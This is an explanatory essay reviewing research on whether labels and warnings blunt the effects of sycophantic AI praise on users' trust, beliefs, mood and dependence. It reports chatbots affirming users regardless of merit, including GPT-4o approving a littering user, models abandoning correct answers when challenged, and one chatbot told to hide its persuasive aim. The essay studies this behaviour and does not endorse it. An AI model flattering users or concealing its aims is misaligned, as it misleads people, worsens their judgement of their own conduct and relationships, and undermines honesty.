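# Does Telling People That Praise Is Automated Weaken Its Effects?

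## What is disclosed, and what praise can change

Chatbots often praise the people who use them. They compliment drafts, call questions insightful and take the user's side in arguments with friends and family. Legislators increasingly require notices telling users that they are talking to a machine, and some are considering notices that also warn about flattery. The assumption is that people who know where praise comes from will give it less weight. Psychologists were testing similar assumptions by the 1970s, using false test results. Whether the assumption about chatbots holds depends a good deal on what people learn from the notice and which effect of the praise is measured.

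In one conversation, a user describes a quarrel with a friend, who is hurt that she left them out of a weekend trip. A banner above the chat reads "This chatbot is AI, not human." The chatbot replies that her choice was understandable and that she did nothing wrong.

The quarrel is hypothetical, but the set-up comes from a real study, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). In it, 2,610 people discussed a dispute from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and saw one of three banners or none. The researchers had instructed the model to treat whatever the user had done as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". The banner in the example doesn't tell the user about this instruction.

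### What a notice can reveal

An identity label, like the banner above, reveals only that the source is an AI. Someone who has opened a chatbot on purpose already knows this. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) put a prominent label on a chatbot that argued for particular policies. Afterwards, 98–99% of participants knew they had talked to an AI chatbot, whether or not they had seen the label.

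A behaviour warning describes how the system tends to act. In the quarrel experiment, one group saw a banner adding that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and another saw the same text plus a line about harm to relationships and well-being. This is more informative, but because it describes only a tendency, a user who thinks she was right can believe it and still conclude that the chatbot is correct this time.

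An intent disclosure gives the system's instructions for the current conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed some participants a card quoting the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position to argue for, the method, and an order to keep the aim hidden. For the quarrel, the equivalent card would quote the "reasonable, justified" line. Anyone who read it would realise that the verdict had been decided before she typed anything.

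It would come close to revealing something else, that the praise did not depend on the person's conduct. A statement of this kind can be called a non-contingency notice, and psychologists used such notices long before chatbots were labelled. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) gave students false feedback on a task and then explained that the results had been random and fixed in advance. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had participants work on a task with a computer, and those who were flattered knew that the flattery was unrelated to their performance. The quarrel experiment also ended with such a notice. After the measurements were over, the researchers told everyone that the chatbot's stance was part of the design and not a judgement of them.

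A non-contingency notice removes one reason for the user to think she was right, but it does not imply that she was wrong. A user who fully accepted the notice would return to whatever she believed before the conversation, and she may well have already believed she was right.

### What praise can change

Ibrahim and colleagues asked separately about participants' *appraisal of the source* and their *beliefs*. For appraisal, they asked how much participants trusted the system, how objective it seemed and how good its replies were. For belief, participants rated whether their own behaviour had been right or wrong, and whether they should apologise or do something to make things better. A system's influence is the change it makes in such beliefs, self-judgements and intentions.

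The experiment only partly measured *mood*. Participants rated how far the chatbot had made them feel understood, accepted and cared for, which partly reflects their opinion of the chatbot. *Dependence* means returning to a system, or preferring it to other people, in ways that are hard to give up or that crowd out other support. Participants answered only one related question, about how likely they were to use the model again for similar problems. People also return to things simply because they are useful, so an answer of "very likely" is at best an early sign of dependence.

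A user who takes the behaviour warning seriously may decide that the chatbot is biased and still not change her view of the quarrel. The chatbot gave her arguments (the car had four seats, the friend cancelled last time), and they are no weaker because a flatterer made them. The warning also contains nothing about the friend, so it can't supply what the chatbot left out. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that affirming chatbots mention the other person less often, and leave people surer that they were right and less willing to make amends.

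The reverse might also happen. A lonely man who reads for the tenth time that his companion is not human may feel worse, even though his opinion of the chatbot, his opinion of himself and his intention to log on again have not changed. A study that measured only trust would count the warning as a success in her case and miss the harm in his.

### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to affirm users whether or not the affirmation is warranted. Affirmation here covers praise, validation and agreement, directed at a person, their actions or their views. Because sycophancy is a pattern across conversations rather than a single remark, the chatbot in the quarrel is sycophantic even towards users who behaved well and whose affirmation was warranted.

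Researchers do not all use the word "sycophancy" that way. For *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers on the subject and surveyed 106 experts, 47 of whom had written one of those papers. Of the experts, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but they agreed much less about what it is. Each rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Abandoning a correct answer when the user pushes back had the highest average rating, 2.13, and unwarranted praise averaged 1.74. Leaving out feedback that might hurt the user's feelings averaged only 0.39, deferential language 0.21, and a generally positive tone −0.64. The averages across all 106 experts were very reliable (0.96, where 1 is perfect), but the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18, so one expert's ratings are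 a poor guide to another's.

The confusion has practical results. Ye and colleagues cite two benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) that rank Google's Gemini at opposite ends. One tests whether a model gives in to factual challenges, and the other tests how it handles requests for personal advice. Of the 70 papers, 44 dealt with giving in on checkable claims and 12 with explicit praise of the user's character, abilities or work, so much of what researchers know about "sycophancy" is not about praise.

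In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) score how much praise a reply contains (P) and estimate how much the situation warrants (W). W rises with the quality of what the user did and falls with the ability expected of that user. They define excess praise as max(0, P − W), so a reply with too little praise scores zero. By this measure, telling a five-year-old "You got it RIGHT!" after a simple sum is fine, but congratulating an engineer on a similar sum is excessive. When they tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 Anthropic model, they found excessive praise mostly in subjects without definite correct answers. It appeared in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning and 0.3% of replies about chemistry.

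Quarrels have no agreed correct answer either, so researchers compare the chatbot's judgments with people's. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, took posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were at fault. One user found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. The human verdict, taken from the top-voted comment, was that he was in the wrong, but GPT-4o called his intention to clean up "commendable". The top-voted comment isn't necessarily morally correct, but it is a usable standard for checking whether a chatbot is more lenient than people are.

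A reply can be warm without being sycophantic, at least in principle. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that a reply is sycophantic only if the user has signalled a belief, preference or self-image, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift reduces the reply's truthfulness or critical scrutiny. Politeness, empathy and genuine agreement do not qualify by themselves. A chatbot could tell the user that falling out with a friend is miserable and still ask how the friend found out about the trip.

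Warmth and flattery are hard to separate in practice. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained for warmth gave more wrong answers, and that the gap was wider when the user had stated a belief. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating chatbots, divides perceived sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, and people associate the excitement with good qualities. Experimenters can hold warmth constant, as in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), where every chatbot had the same instructions on tone and differed only in whether it affirmed the user's views. Users can't do this, so a banner warning them about flattery may also make them distrust the chatbot's warmth, some of which may have been worth having.

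### Reading the numbers

Experiments on praise measure differences between groups on scales that vary from study to study. To compare these differences, researchers divide each one by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. The result is called d, or g if it is corrected for small samples. By convention, a value of 0.2 is a small effect.

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study of the political chatbot, participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. People who saw the identity label moved an estimated 0.06 points further towards the chatbot's position than people who saw no label. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference smaller than 3.7 points as practically nothing. That limit corresponds to a d of 0.15, which implies a standard deviation of about 25 points (3.7 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 25). If scores follow a bell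 curve, a d of 0.15 means that a random person from the higher group outscores a random person from the lower group about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups didn't differ.

The 0.06-point difference could be due to chance, so we also need the confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. A method that produces 90% intervals gives one containing the true value in nine studies out of ten. Here the 90% interval ran from −1.97 to 2.08 points, which passes the equivalence test because it lies entirely within ±3.7. This is a stronger result than "no significant difference". If the interval had run from −5 to 1, the difference would still have been non-significant because the interval included zero, but the label could plausibly have reduced the chatbot's influence by five points. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, complains that researchers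 often infer from a non-significant result that an effect is absent.

Even if the result passes the test, the label may have had some effect. The chatbot moved attitudes by 12.6 points in the group without a label, and the interval includes reductions of up to about a sixth of that.

The conclusion depends heavily on where the limit is set. Pain research has a fairly natural limit. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of 9 mm on a 100 mm scale, the point at which patients with lower back pain feel "slightly better" rather than "equal". A comparable limit is hard to identify for feeling in the right about a quarrel. Both chatbot experiments used 0.15, which is defensible but a judgement call.

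### Four views and what they predict

One view is that disclosure makes praise worthless, because praise matters only when it comes from someone who might have withheld it. Another is that people discount the source, giving its message less weight because something other than its truth explains it, but are moved anyway. In an early example, Fogg and Nass's participants enjoyed compliments they knew to be empty. A more hopeful view is that openly automated encouragement can still help, much as an open-label placebo, an inert treatment given to patients who know it is inert, might. A fourth view is that reminders may do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper in which the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and a colleague argue that mandatory reminders will do little for people who knowingly seek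 out a chatbot and could deepen the distress of those who are already isolated.

The table shows what each view predicts once people know that praise is automated. Some of these predictions are extrapolations, and not all proponents of a view would agree with every prediction listed for it.

| View | Appraisal of the source | Belief | Mood | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure removes the value of praise | Falls | Praise stops shifting it | The lift disappears | Falls |
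| People discount the source but are moved anyway | Falls | Praise still shifts it | The lift remains | Stated wish to return may fall; habits change less |
| Openly automated encouragement can help | Holds steady | Confidence to try may rise; no prediction about who was right | The lift remains | No firm prediction |
| Reminders can do harm | Little change, since users already know | Little change | Worsens, above all for isolated people | Little reduction, perhaps an increase |

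Effects on mood best distinguish these views, but mood is one of the outcomes the warning-label experiment measured least directly. A lift in mood that survives disclosure may be welcome, but it is a problem if people discount the praise and still come away falsely convinced that they are right.

The predictions also assume that users learn something new from the notice. If an identity label has no effect, the praise may work just as well when users know it is automated, or users may have already discounted it before they saw the label. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations if nearly all participants already know that the source is a machine. A non-contingency notice is a fairer test of whether disclosure makes praise less valuable, because a user can know that she is talking to an AI and still believe that it assessed what she did.

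## The case that disclosure takes the value out of praise

When a friend reads a draft and calls it good, the writer learns something about the draft. He also learns that she gave up an evening for it and thinks well of him. On the view that disclosure makes praise worthless, her regard is what he mostly wanted, and a machine has none to give. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People value praise as a sign that someone has paid attention to them and approves.
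2. A chatbot neither pays attention nor approves in the relevant sense.
3. So anyone who learns that praise came from a chatbot learns that it isn't a sign of these things, and it loses its value.

The psychologist Anat Perry has made a similar case about empathy. The blog post *Why your brain doesn't trust robot hugs* (2026) summarises her view that people use another person's empathy to judge how that person feels about them. A friend who is upset on your behalf today will presumably help you move house next month. A chatbot's sympathy doesn't support that kind of expectation.

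### Regard, information and comfort

The claim about regard seems true of much praise, but not all. If a chess program marks a move as brilliant, the player has good reason to be pleased, even though the program doesn't think well of anyone. She values the information about the move. An identity label leaves that information intact, whereas a non-contingency notice would destroy it. So even if the argument works, an identity label should remove only the part of the value that depends on regard.

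Praise can also be comforting. *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) examines how a chatbot's expressions of empathy make people feel, and proposes that such expressions could improve human welfare despite serious pitfalls. A philosophical reply to Perry, *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, denies that the value of empathy depends only on what the recipient thinks of its source. A parent's empathy is good for a child whether or not the child believes it is genuine. That is true, but a parent's empathy also leads her to feed and protect the child. A compliment often leads to nothing further, so if the recipient doesn't believe it is sincere, it is harder to see what value it has beyond a pleasant moment.

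Whether a chatbot pays attention depends on what counts as attention. It responds to the details of what someone wrote, and it can be good at inferring how they feel. But its replies are also formulaic. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* reports that 83–90% of language models' empathic replies fitted a single template, while people's replies were more varied.

Approval is a bigger problem for the chatbot. A person's approval is informative partly because she could have withheld it, and her attention is informative partly because it is limited. Desmond Ong, a psychologist quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, points out that he can text an AI at 2 a.m. and get a long, patient reply. That is an advantage for someone awake and miserable at that hour. But the reply doesn't show that the chatbot cares about that person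 in particular, as a friend's reply would, because the chatbot answers everyone at any hour.

The argument also depends on people believing all this about machines and thinking of it when they read the praise. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) write that people see AI as unable to truly feel, care or be invested in a relationship. Experiments can test whether that belief takes the value out of the praise.

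### Who wrote the reply, and who people thought wrote it

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, separated the effect of a message's actual source from the effect of its stated source. They asked people to record a description of a complicated situation in their lives. One woman was torn about sending her son to live with his father, and another was caring for her partner, who had been seriously injured by a car. Either another person or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, then wrote a reply meant to make the speaker feel understood. The researchers kept the replies similar in length and labeled each as coming from a person or from Bing Chat, regardless of its actual source. About 455 people came back to read the replies.

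Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much the reply made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for, and the average was their "feeling heard" score. This score measures validation more directly than praise, but Bing Chat also gave praise, calling the woman with the injured partner "very brave and compassionate". The label on her reply correctly named Bing Chat as the author, and she rated the reply 7 on all six items.

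Most people gave lower ratings. A Korean university teaching page, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습* ("Practice in experiments and statistical analysis"), reruns the analysis on the study's public data. The table shows the resulting differences in points on the seven-point scales.

| Rating | AI label compared with human label | AI-written compared with human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | −0.68 | +0.57 |
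| Accuracy of the reply | −0.32 | +0.69 |
| Responder understood me | −0.70 | +0.72 |
| Connection to the responder | −0.93 | +0.64 |

The AI label lowered feeling heard from 5.81 to 5.13, a d of 0.49, which is more than twice what researchers usually call small.

Bing Chat's replies did better than people's partly because it judged emotions more accurately. Participants had rated how strongly they felt six emotions, and both Bing Chat and the human repliers guessed those ratings. For sadness, Bing Chat was off by 1.25 points on average and the humans by 1.58. It was also closer on fear, disgust and happiness, but not on anger. In a follow-up study, its replies scored higher than people's on emotional support (5.76 against 4.64) but lower on practical support (3.28 against 4.31). The human repliers were untrained strangers, whom most of us probably don't turn to for comfort.

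Bing Chat's replies scored higher than the humans' by d = 0.45 among people who saw a human label and by d = 0.43 among people who saw an AI label, so the quality of the reply mattered about equally to both groups. If learning the source removed the value of a reply, people who thought Bing Chat had written to them should have got little out of even a good one. The AI label lowered scores by roughly the same amount whether Bing Chat or a human had written the reply. The average score with that label was still well above the midpoint of 4, but the study had no group that received no reply, so it is hard to know how much of that score was due to the replies.

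The penalty for the label and the advantage of the better writing were about the same size. Wakslak says in Medical Xpress' *Artificial intelligence can help people feel heard, study finds* (2024) that they essentially cancel out. Ovsyannikova and colleagues (2025) go further in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, describing correctly labelled AI and human replies as equivalent for feeling heard. That is a little too strong, because the difference was d = −0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.20. This would fail an equivalence test with the limit of 0.15 that the chatbot experiments used, and honest labelling could still leave AI somewhat behind.

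Lost regard may not explain the whole 0.68-point fall in feeling heard. A summary's accuracy doesn't depend on who wrote it, so the 0.32-point fall in rated accuracy looks more like a general distrust of machines. If the same distrust lowered feeling heard by a similar amount, it would account for a little under half of that fall. Lost regard could account for the rest, and the larger fall in connection fits this, but the split is only a rough guess.

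The argument also implies that people who attribute more of a mind to the chatbot should lose less when they learn that it wrote to them. The amount of mind that participants attributed to Bing Chat did change the label's effect on connection, but for feeling heard, the evidence of such a link was too weak to rely on. Liking for Bing Chat predicted the label's effect better. Among people who felt neutral about it, replies labeled as human scored 0.90 points higher. That advantage shrank by 0.41 points with each step up the liking scale, which ran from −3 to 3, so it had almost vanished at +2. Some of these people may have liked Bing Chat because they liked its reply.

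### The same words with different labels

*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies, with 6,282 participants, in which an AI wrote every reply to people's emotional situations but each reply was labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. When participants thought a reply came from a person, they found it more empathic and supportive, and they reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. The pattern held across several language models, reply lengths and response delays.

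Rubin and colleagues divide empathy into understanding someone's feelings, sharing them, and caring about the person. The gap between the labels came mainly from replies that stressed sharing feelings and caring. This is probably the best evidence for the argument from regard. A machine can work out why someone is upset, but if it writes that its heart aches for them, most readers will think it is making that up. A general distrust of machines would more likely have lowered the ratings of all three kinds of reply.

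Some participants whose reply was labeled as human suspected, without any prompting, that an AI had helped with it, and they rated it as less empathic and supportive. The suspicion may have lowered their ratings, but the causation may also run the other way, because a reply that feels flat is more likely to make someone suspect an AI.

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* compared medical advice labeled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human with AI. Participants rated the advice as less empathic under the AI label than under the human one (d = 0.27), and adding a human to the AI label didn't raise the rating. This fits Rubin and colleagues' finding about suspected AI help. But reliability ratings fell by about as much (d = 0.28), and a patient doesn't need a doctor's regard to find the doctor's advice reliable. General distrust of AI would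 explain the results just as well.

In Rubin and colleagues' research, participants consistently chose a human when they wanted emotional engagement. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, they were even willing to wait days or weeks for a person's reply when a chatbot's was available at once. Their willingness to wait suggests they valued the human reply more, and it is stronger evidence than a rating, which takes little effort to give.

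### Choosing humans, preferring the machine's replies

If people want human regard, they should choose it when they are free to choose and know the source. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) tested this in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, using accurate labels throughout. In three of their four studies, participants imagined a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. They then picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or a deck marked "AI", read a reply from that source and rated it. In the fourth, participants described six situations from their own lives and chose a source for each, knowing they would later receive real replies to two of them.

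Across the four studies, participants chose the human over the AI 57.1%, 57.8%, 62.1% and 58.4% of the time. Yet in every study, they rated the AI replies they had chosen as more empathic than the human replies they had chosen, and said the AI replies made them feel more heard. Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox".

A defender of the argument can reasonably answer that if people choose humans even though the humans write worse replies, they must want something other than well-written replies, and regard is an obvious candidate. Wenger and colleagues also found that AI replies did not robustly outperform high-quality human replies on connection to the responder or on authenticity, the ratings closest to regard.

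But the preference for humans was modest. Someone who thought machine empathy was worthless would pick the human nearly every time, but about a quarter of participants in the first and last studies picked the AI most of the time. Curiosity may have moved the figures towards 50% when people made 20 choices, but it is a weaker explanation in the fourth study, where they made six choices about their own troubles. People who knew that a machine had written to them also still said they felt comforted, cared for and validated. This evidence counts heavily against the claim that disclosure removes *all* the value, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that disclosure removes something people would rather have.

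Another problem with using the first three studies to test the argument is that their replies were all collected in advance, so even a human-written reply was no sign that anyone had paid attention to the participant. Only the fourth study had a person read about the participant's own situation and write back. The AI's lead in feeling heard was 0.84 points in the second study and 0.26 in the fourth. This difference may or may not mean that personal attention helped the humans, because the lead was also small in the third study (0.21), where the humans' replies were pre-written but came from crisis responders and other writers selected for quality.

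Perry and others have argued that human empathy is valuable partly because it takes effort, which shows the recipient that she matters. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort went with a rise of 1.00 in rated empathy for human replies and 0.59 for AI replies. Surprisingly, participants also thought that more effort had gone into the AI replies. They may have answered as if the AI were a person, as Wenger and colleagues suggest, or they may have actually perceived effort in a long and careful reply. Either way, people can know that a machine wrote to them without concluding that it made no effort, and the argument holds only if they draw that conclusion.

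### Disclosure at work

All the results so far are ratings or choices, but *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) measured how well people did their jobs. A financial company in Asia randomly assigned 265 new call-centre employees, who collected overdue loan payments, to receive daily feedback from an AI system or from experienced managers. It also randomised whether the feedback emails named a manager or the AI system as their source, and the emails named the wrong source for about half of the employees.

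Employees who actually received AI feedback collected 12.9% more money than those who received managers' feedback, apparently because the AI found more mistakes and suggested more ways to correct each one. Employees who believed their feedback came from the AI collected 5.4% less than those who believed it came from a manager. As in Yin, Jia and Wakslak's experiment, disclosure reduced the benefit of better content but didn't cancel it. Employees who knowingly received AI feedback still collected about 7% more than those who knowingly received a manager's.

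The feedback contained only corrections, though, and no praise. Employees didn't need anyone's regard to benefit from having their mistakes pointed out, but disclosure still hurt them. In a survey after the experiment, employees who believed the AI had assessed them trusted the feedback less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI. They also corrected fewer of their mistakes over the month. The effect was clear only among the newest employees, who had been there for about three months or less. A debt collector's fear of being replaced has little to do with why a chatbot's compliment might feel hollow, so the 5.4% isn't a good estimate of how disclosure affects praise. But the experiment does show that an AI label can do harm when no one's regard is at stake, which is a reason to be cautious about attributing other label effects to lost regard.

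### Losing a human is different from labelling a machine

The experiments with assigned labels are all limited by comparing people who think a human wrote to them with people who think an AI did. Yin, Jia and Wakslak's experiment found a difference of 0.68 points between these groups, but it had no group without a label, so the human label may have raised scores as much as the AI label lowered them.

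A chatbot user, by contrast, already knows that she is talking to a machine, so a banner saying so can't end a belief that the praise comes from a human. If the argument from regard is right, the praise never carried any regard, and any benefit she still gets from it doesn't depend on regard. The banner might still remind her that she is talking to a machine during a conversation that feels human, but none of these experiments compared a chatbot with a label to the same chatbot without one.

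The results apply more directly when people would otherwise assume that a person wrote the message, such as a manager's congratulations or a colleague's condolence note. Disclosure gives them new information in these cases, and Rubin and colleagues' results suggest that warm messages would lose the most value. In the Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, Perry worries that perceived sincerity may begin to disappear as people come to assume that every message is AI-generated. Genuine praise from people would then lose value too, whether or not AI messages were labeled.

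The outcomes are also limited, because feeling heard, rated empathy and choice of source mostly reflect appraisal and mood. Bing Chat told the woman who was thinking of sending her son away, "You are not a failure as a mom". She knew that a chatbot had written the reply, and she gave it a 6 for feeling understood and a 5 for feeling affirmed. Those ratings don't show whether she later thought better of herself as a mother, or would have believed the same sentence more readily from a person.

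## The case that people discount flattery and are moved by it anyway

A shop assistant tells a customer that a coat could have been made for him. He suspects that she says this about every coat in the shop, but he still stands a little straighter in front of the mirror. People who think flattery works even on those who see through it would explain that his suspicion affects what he believes about the compliment but not how it makes him feel.

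Psychologists call this a dual-attitudes account. When a saleswoman compliments a customer, he first feels pleased, because people like hearing good things about themselves, and some of that feeling attaches to her. This forms his *implicit attitude*, which he may not be aware of. If he has the time and interest, he then asks himself why she said it, remembers that she works on commission, and lowers his opinion of her. This considered opinion is his *explicit attitude*. The account's distinctive claim is that the correction doesn't replace the first reaction. Both remain, and the favourable one can still guide what he does when he is in a hurry, distracted or no longer thinking about her commission.

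If this is right, telling people that praise is automated helps them only with the correction. It gives them a better reason to discount the flatterer, which many would have done anyway, but it doesn't change their pleasant first reaction. Trust should fall while most of the influence remains, which is roughly what happened when Ibrahim and colleagues put warnings on an affirming chatbot.

### The department-store leaflet

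Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, marketing researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tested the account in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010). They gave participants a leaflet from a fictional department store that praised readers' sense of style. The store couldn't have known how they dressed, and it obviously wanted to sell to them. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, participants overwhelmingly recognised the leaflet as flattery with an ulterior motive.

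In one experiment, some participants had five seconds to answer each question about the leaflet and the store, while others had no time limit. Correcting for a flatterer's motive takes time, so the five-second answers should mostly reflect people's first reaction. According to HKUST, the hurried participants rated both the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more positively.

Another experiment measured choices instead of ratings. After reading the leaflets, participants picked a coupon from either the store that had flattered them or one that hadn't. Some chose at once and others chose three days later. Of those who chose at once, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, so the flattery had gained the store very little. Of those who chose three days later, 80% did. Chan and Sengupta had predicted this difference because they expected people's considered doubts to come to mind less easily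 after a delay, so their first reaction would influence the choice more.

A third experiment tested whether bad news about the store would weaken the favourable reaction. Participants read that the store had a limited range of clothes, high prices and other drawbacks. Their considered opinion of it fell, but their implicit attitude remained as favourable as before.

The same experiment suggested a defence against flattery. Some participants first wrote about a trait they valued in themselves, an exercise called self-affirmation, and then read the leaflet. According to HKUST's summary, flattery did not affect these people. That may be too strong, because the summary's evidence is that their quick ratings were lower than those of people who hadn't done the exercise, and Scientific American reports only that self-affirmation "tempered" the effect. Participants who instead wrote about something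 they wanted to change in themselves were more affected by the flattery. Both results fit the idea that flattery appeals to a wish to feel good about oneself. They also suggest that praise may work best on people who feel inadequate, and some people presumably turn to a chatbot in that state.

Quick ratings were also better than considered ratings at predicting how likely people said they were to shop at the store and join its club. The American Marketing Association applies this to business in *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, which advises managers to flatter even customers they barely know.

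### What a five-second answer measures

Some of these results can be explained without two attitudes. Someone with five seconds to answer may have only one opinion of the store and not have finished forming it. The sincerity ratings make this more plausible. If the hurried participants had seen through the leaflet and liked it anyway, they should have rated the store as insincere but appealing. Instead they rated it as more sincere than the unhurried participants did, which suggests that many of them hadn't yet started to doubt it. Five seconds may also have been too short to take the bad news about the store into account, which would explain why it had little effect on quick ratings.

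The favourable reaction to the leaflet probably had something to do with being its target, and was not just a result of people in a hurry giving higher ratings to everything. HKUST (2016) reports that in Chan and Sengupta's later research, people who watched someone else receive flattery had a negative quick reaction to the flatterer that did not show up in their considered opinion, so quick answers can evidently be harsher than slow ones.

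The coupon experiment is better evidence that something favourable lasts, because it compared people by when they chose rather than how fast they answered. But people might simply have remembered the store and forgotten why they distrusted it. A message from a dubious source sometimes becomes more persuasive as people forget where it came from, which persuasion researchers call a sleeper effect. If that happened here, people had no hidden second attitude, and their doubt just faded faster than their memory of the store. Either explanation is a concern for anyone designing a warning, because people who read a notice on Monday may not have it in mind when they act on Thursday.

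The numbers are also less reliable than they look. HKUST's *The Business of Emotion* mentions 55 students in one of Chan and Sengupta's studies. If the coupon experiment had about 27 people in each group, the gap between 54% and 80% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 50 percentage points. That would still be some evidence of an effect, but its size would be very uncertain. Small studies are also more likely to attract attention when chance has inflated their results.

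Even if the effect is as large as it looks, it is an effect on how people respond to the store. Participants said what they thought of the leaflet and the store and whether they would shop there, but these measures don't show whether they came to think of themselves as better dressed. For chatbots, the closest equivalent is a user who distrusts the compliments but still opens the same app the next week. That would be relevant to dependence, but it wouldn't show whether a user who distrusts the chatbot still comes away surer that she was right about a quarrel.

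### Computers that flatter

Fogg and Nass came closer to that question in 1997 by asking people how well they thought they had done. Their 41 participants worked with a computer on a cooperative task and received one of three kinds of feedback. One group got what the researchers called sincere praise, another got flattery that they knew had nothing to do with their performance, and the third got generic feedback that didn't evaluate them.

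Compared with the generic-feedback group, the flattered participants:

- were in a better mood;
- thought they had performed better;
- rated the interaction more positively;
- thought more highly of the computer.

The people who got sincere praise responded much as those who got flattery did. So a notice that should have made the praise worthless as information had no visible effect on people's mood or their judgement of their own work.

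This supports the claim that flattery moves people more than the claim that they discount it. If people had discounted the flattery, they should have thought less of the computer than the sincerely praised group did, and there was no clear sign of this. One possible reason is that the computer had nothing to gain. A department store flatters people to sell them clothes, but compliments that a program gives regardless of performance are at worst uninformative, so people have little reason to resent them.

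Forty-one people is a very small sample for three groups. If Fogg and Nass divided them evenly, each group had about 14 people, and a difference between two groups would have to reach nearly 0.8 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect of flattery was 0.4 standard deviations, most experiments of this size would fail to detect it, and the estimates in those that did would be about twice as large as the true effect. The evidence that flattery works as well as sincere praise is even weaker. The 95% interval around a difference between two groups of 14 extends about three-quarters of a standard deviation in each direction, so flattery could have worked much less well than sincere praise without this showing in the results.

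*Affective Feedback from Computers and its Effect on Perceived Ability and Affect* (Mishra, 2006) suggests why people didn't hold the flattery against the computer. Mishra repeated an experiment on human praise and blame with computers as the evaluators. Praise from people can backfire. If a teacher warmly congratulates a pupil for solving an easy problem, the pupil may conclude that the teacher didn't expect much of him. Criticism after he fails at a hard problem can have the opposite effect, because it implies that he was capable of solving it. Mishra's participants didn't seem to reason this way about the computer. They took its feedback at face value, and Mishra later recalled in *AI's Honey Trap* that they responded well to praise even for trivial accomplishments on easy tasks.

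Discounting praise depends on asking why someone gave it, and people may not ask this about a machine. In that case, machine praise might sometimes work better than human praise, which is the opposite of what the argument from regard implies. But nobody had told Mishra's participants that the praise was empty. His experiment shows that people don't readily suspect a computer's motives on their own, but it didn't test how they respond when someone else raises the suspicion. Mishra connects the findings to today's sycophantic chatbots, but his computers used very basic text interfaces, and a person who has read about chatbots flattering their users may be warier.

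Both experiments grew out of a theory known as "computers are social actors", according to which people apply social rules to computers without thinking about it. One of the theory's founding experiments found that people politely rated a computer more kindly when it asked them about its own performance. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023), the psychologist Evelien Heyselaar reported a direct replication of that experiment that did not find the effect. She suggested that the theory may work only for new technology. Her result weakens the case for assuming that findings from the 1990s still hold, but she tested politeness, not flattery. The flattery result might not depend on the theory, because people may enjoy a kind sentence whether or not they treat its source as a social being. The theory may also still apply to chatbots if novelty matters, since they are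 newer than desktop computers and much better at conversation.

### Being left out by a computer

If people respond to praise from a source they know to be mechanical, they might also respond to a snub from one. *How low can you go?* (Zadro, Williams and Richardson, 2004) tested this using Cyberball, an online game of catch in which the other players can stop throwing the ball to someone. Earlier research had shown that brief exclusion lowered people's reported sense of belonging, control, self-esteem and meaningful existence, even when they would never meet the other players.

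Zadro and her colleagues tried to make exclusion too trivial to hurt. When participants believed they were playing against a computer, exclusion still hurt about as much as when they believed they were playing against people. It also hurt when they knew that the other players were following a script, though knowing this should have worked like a non-contingency notice.

Some of this distress may have been reasonable, since a player who never gets the ball has lost control over the game, whoever is responsible. It is harder to see why anyone's self-esteem should depend on whether a program throws to them. But people answered the questions soon after the game, when a quick reaction would be strongest, so the results don't show that the reaction lasts. Reactions to exclusion may also differ from reactions to praise. People might react automatically to exclusion because being cast out of a group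 was once dangerous, while failing to enjoy a compliment poses no equally obvious danger.

### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

So far, the lasting effects have mostly been feelings and preferences. Research on *belief perseverance*, the tendency to keep a belief after losing the evidence for it, suggests that people's opinions of their own abilities can also persist, through a different mechanism.

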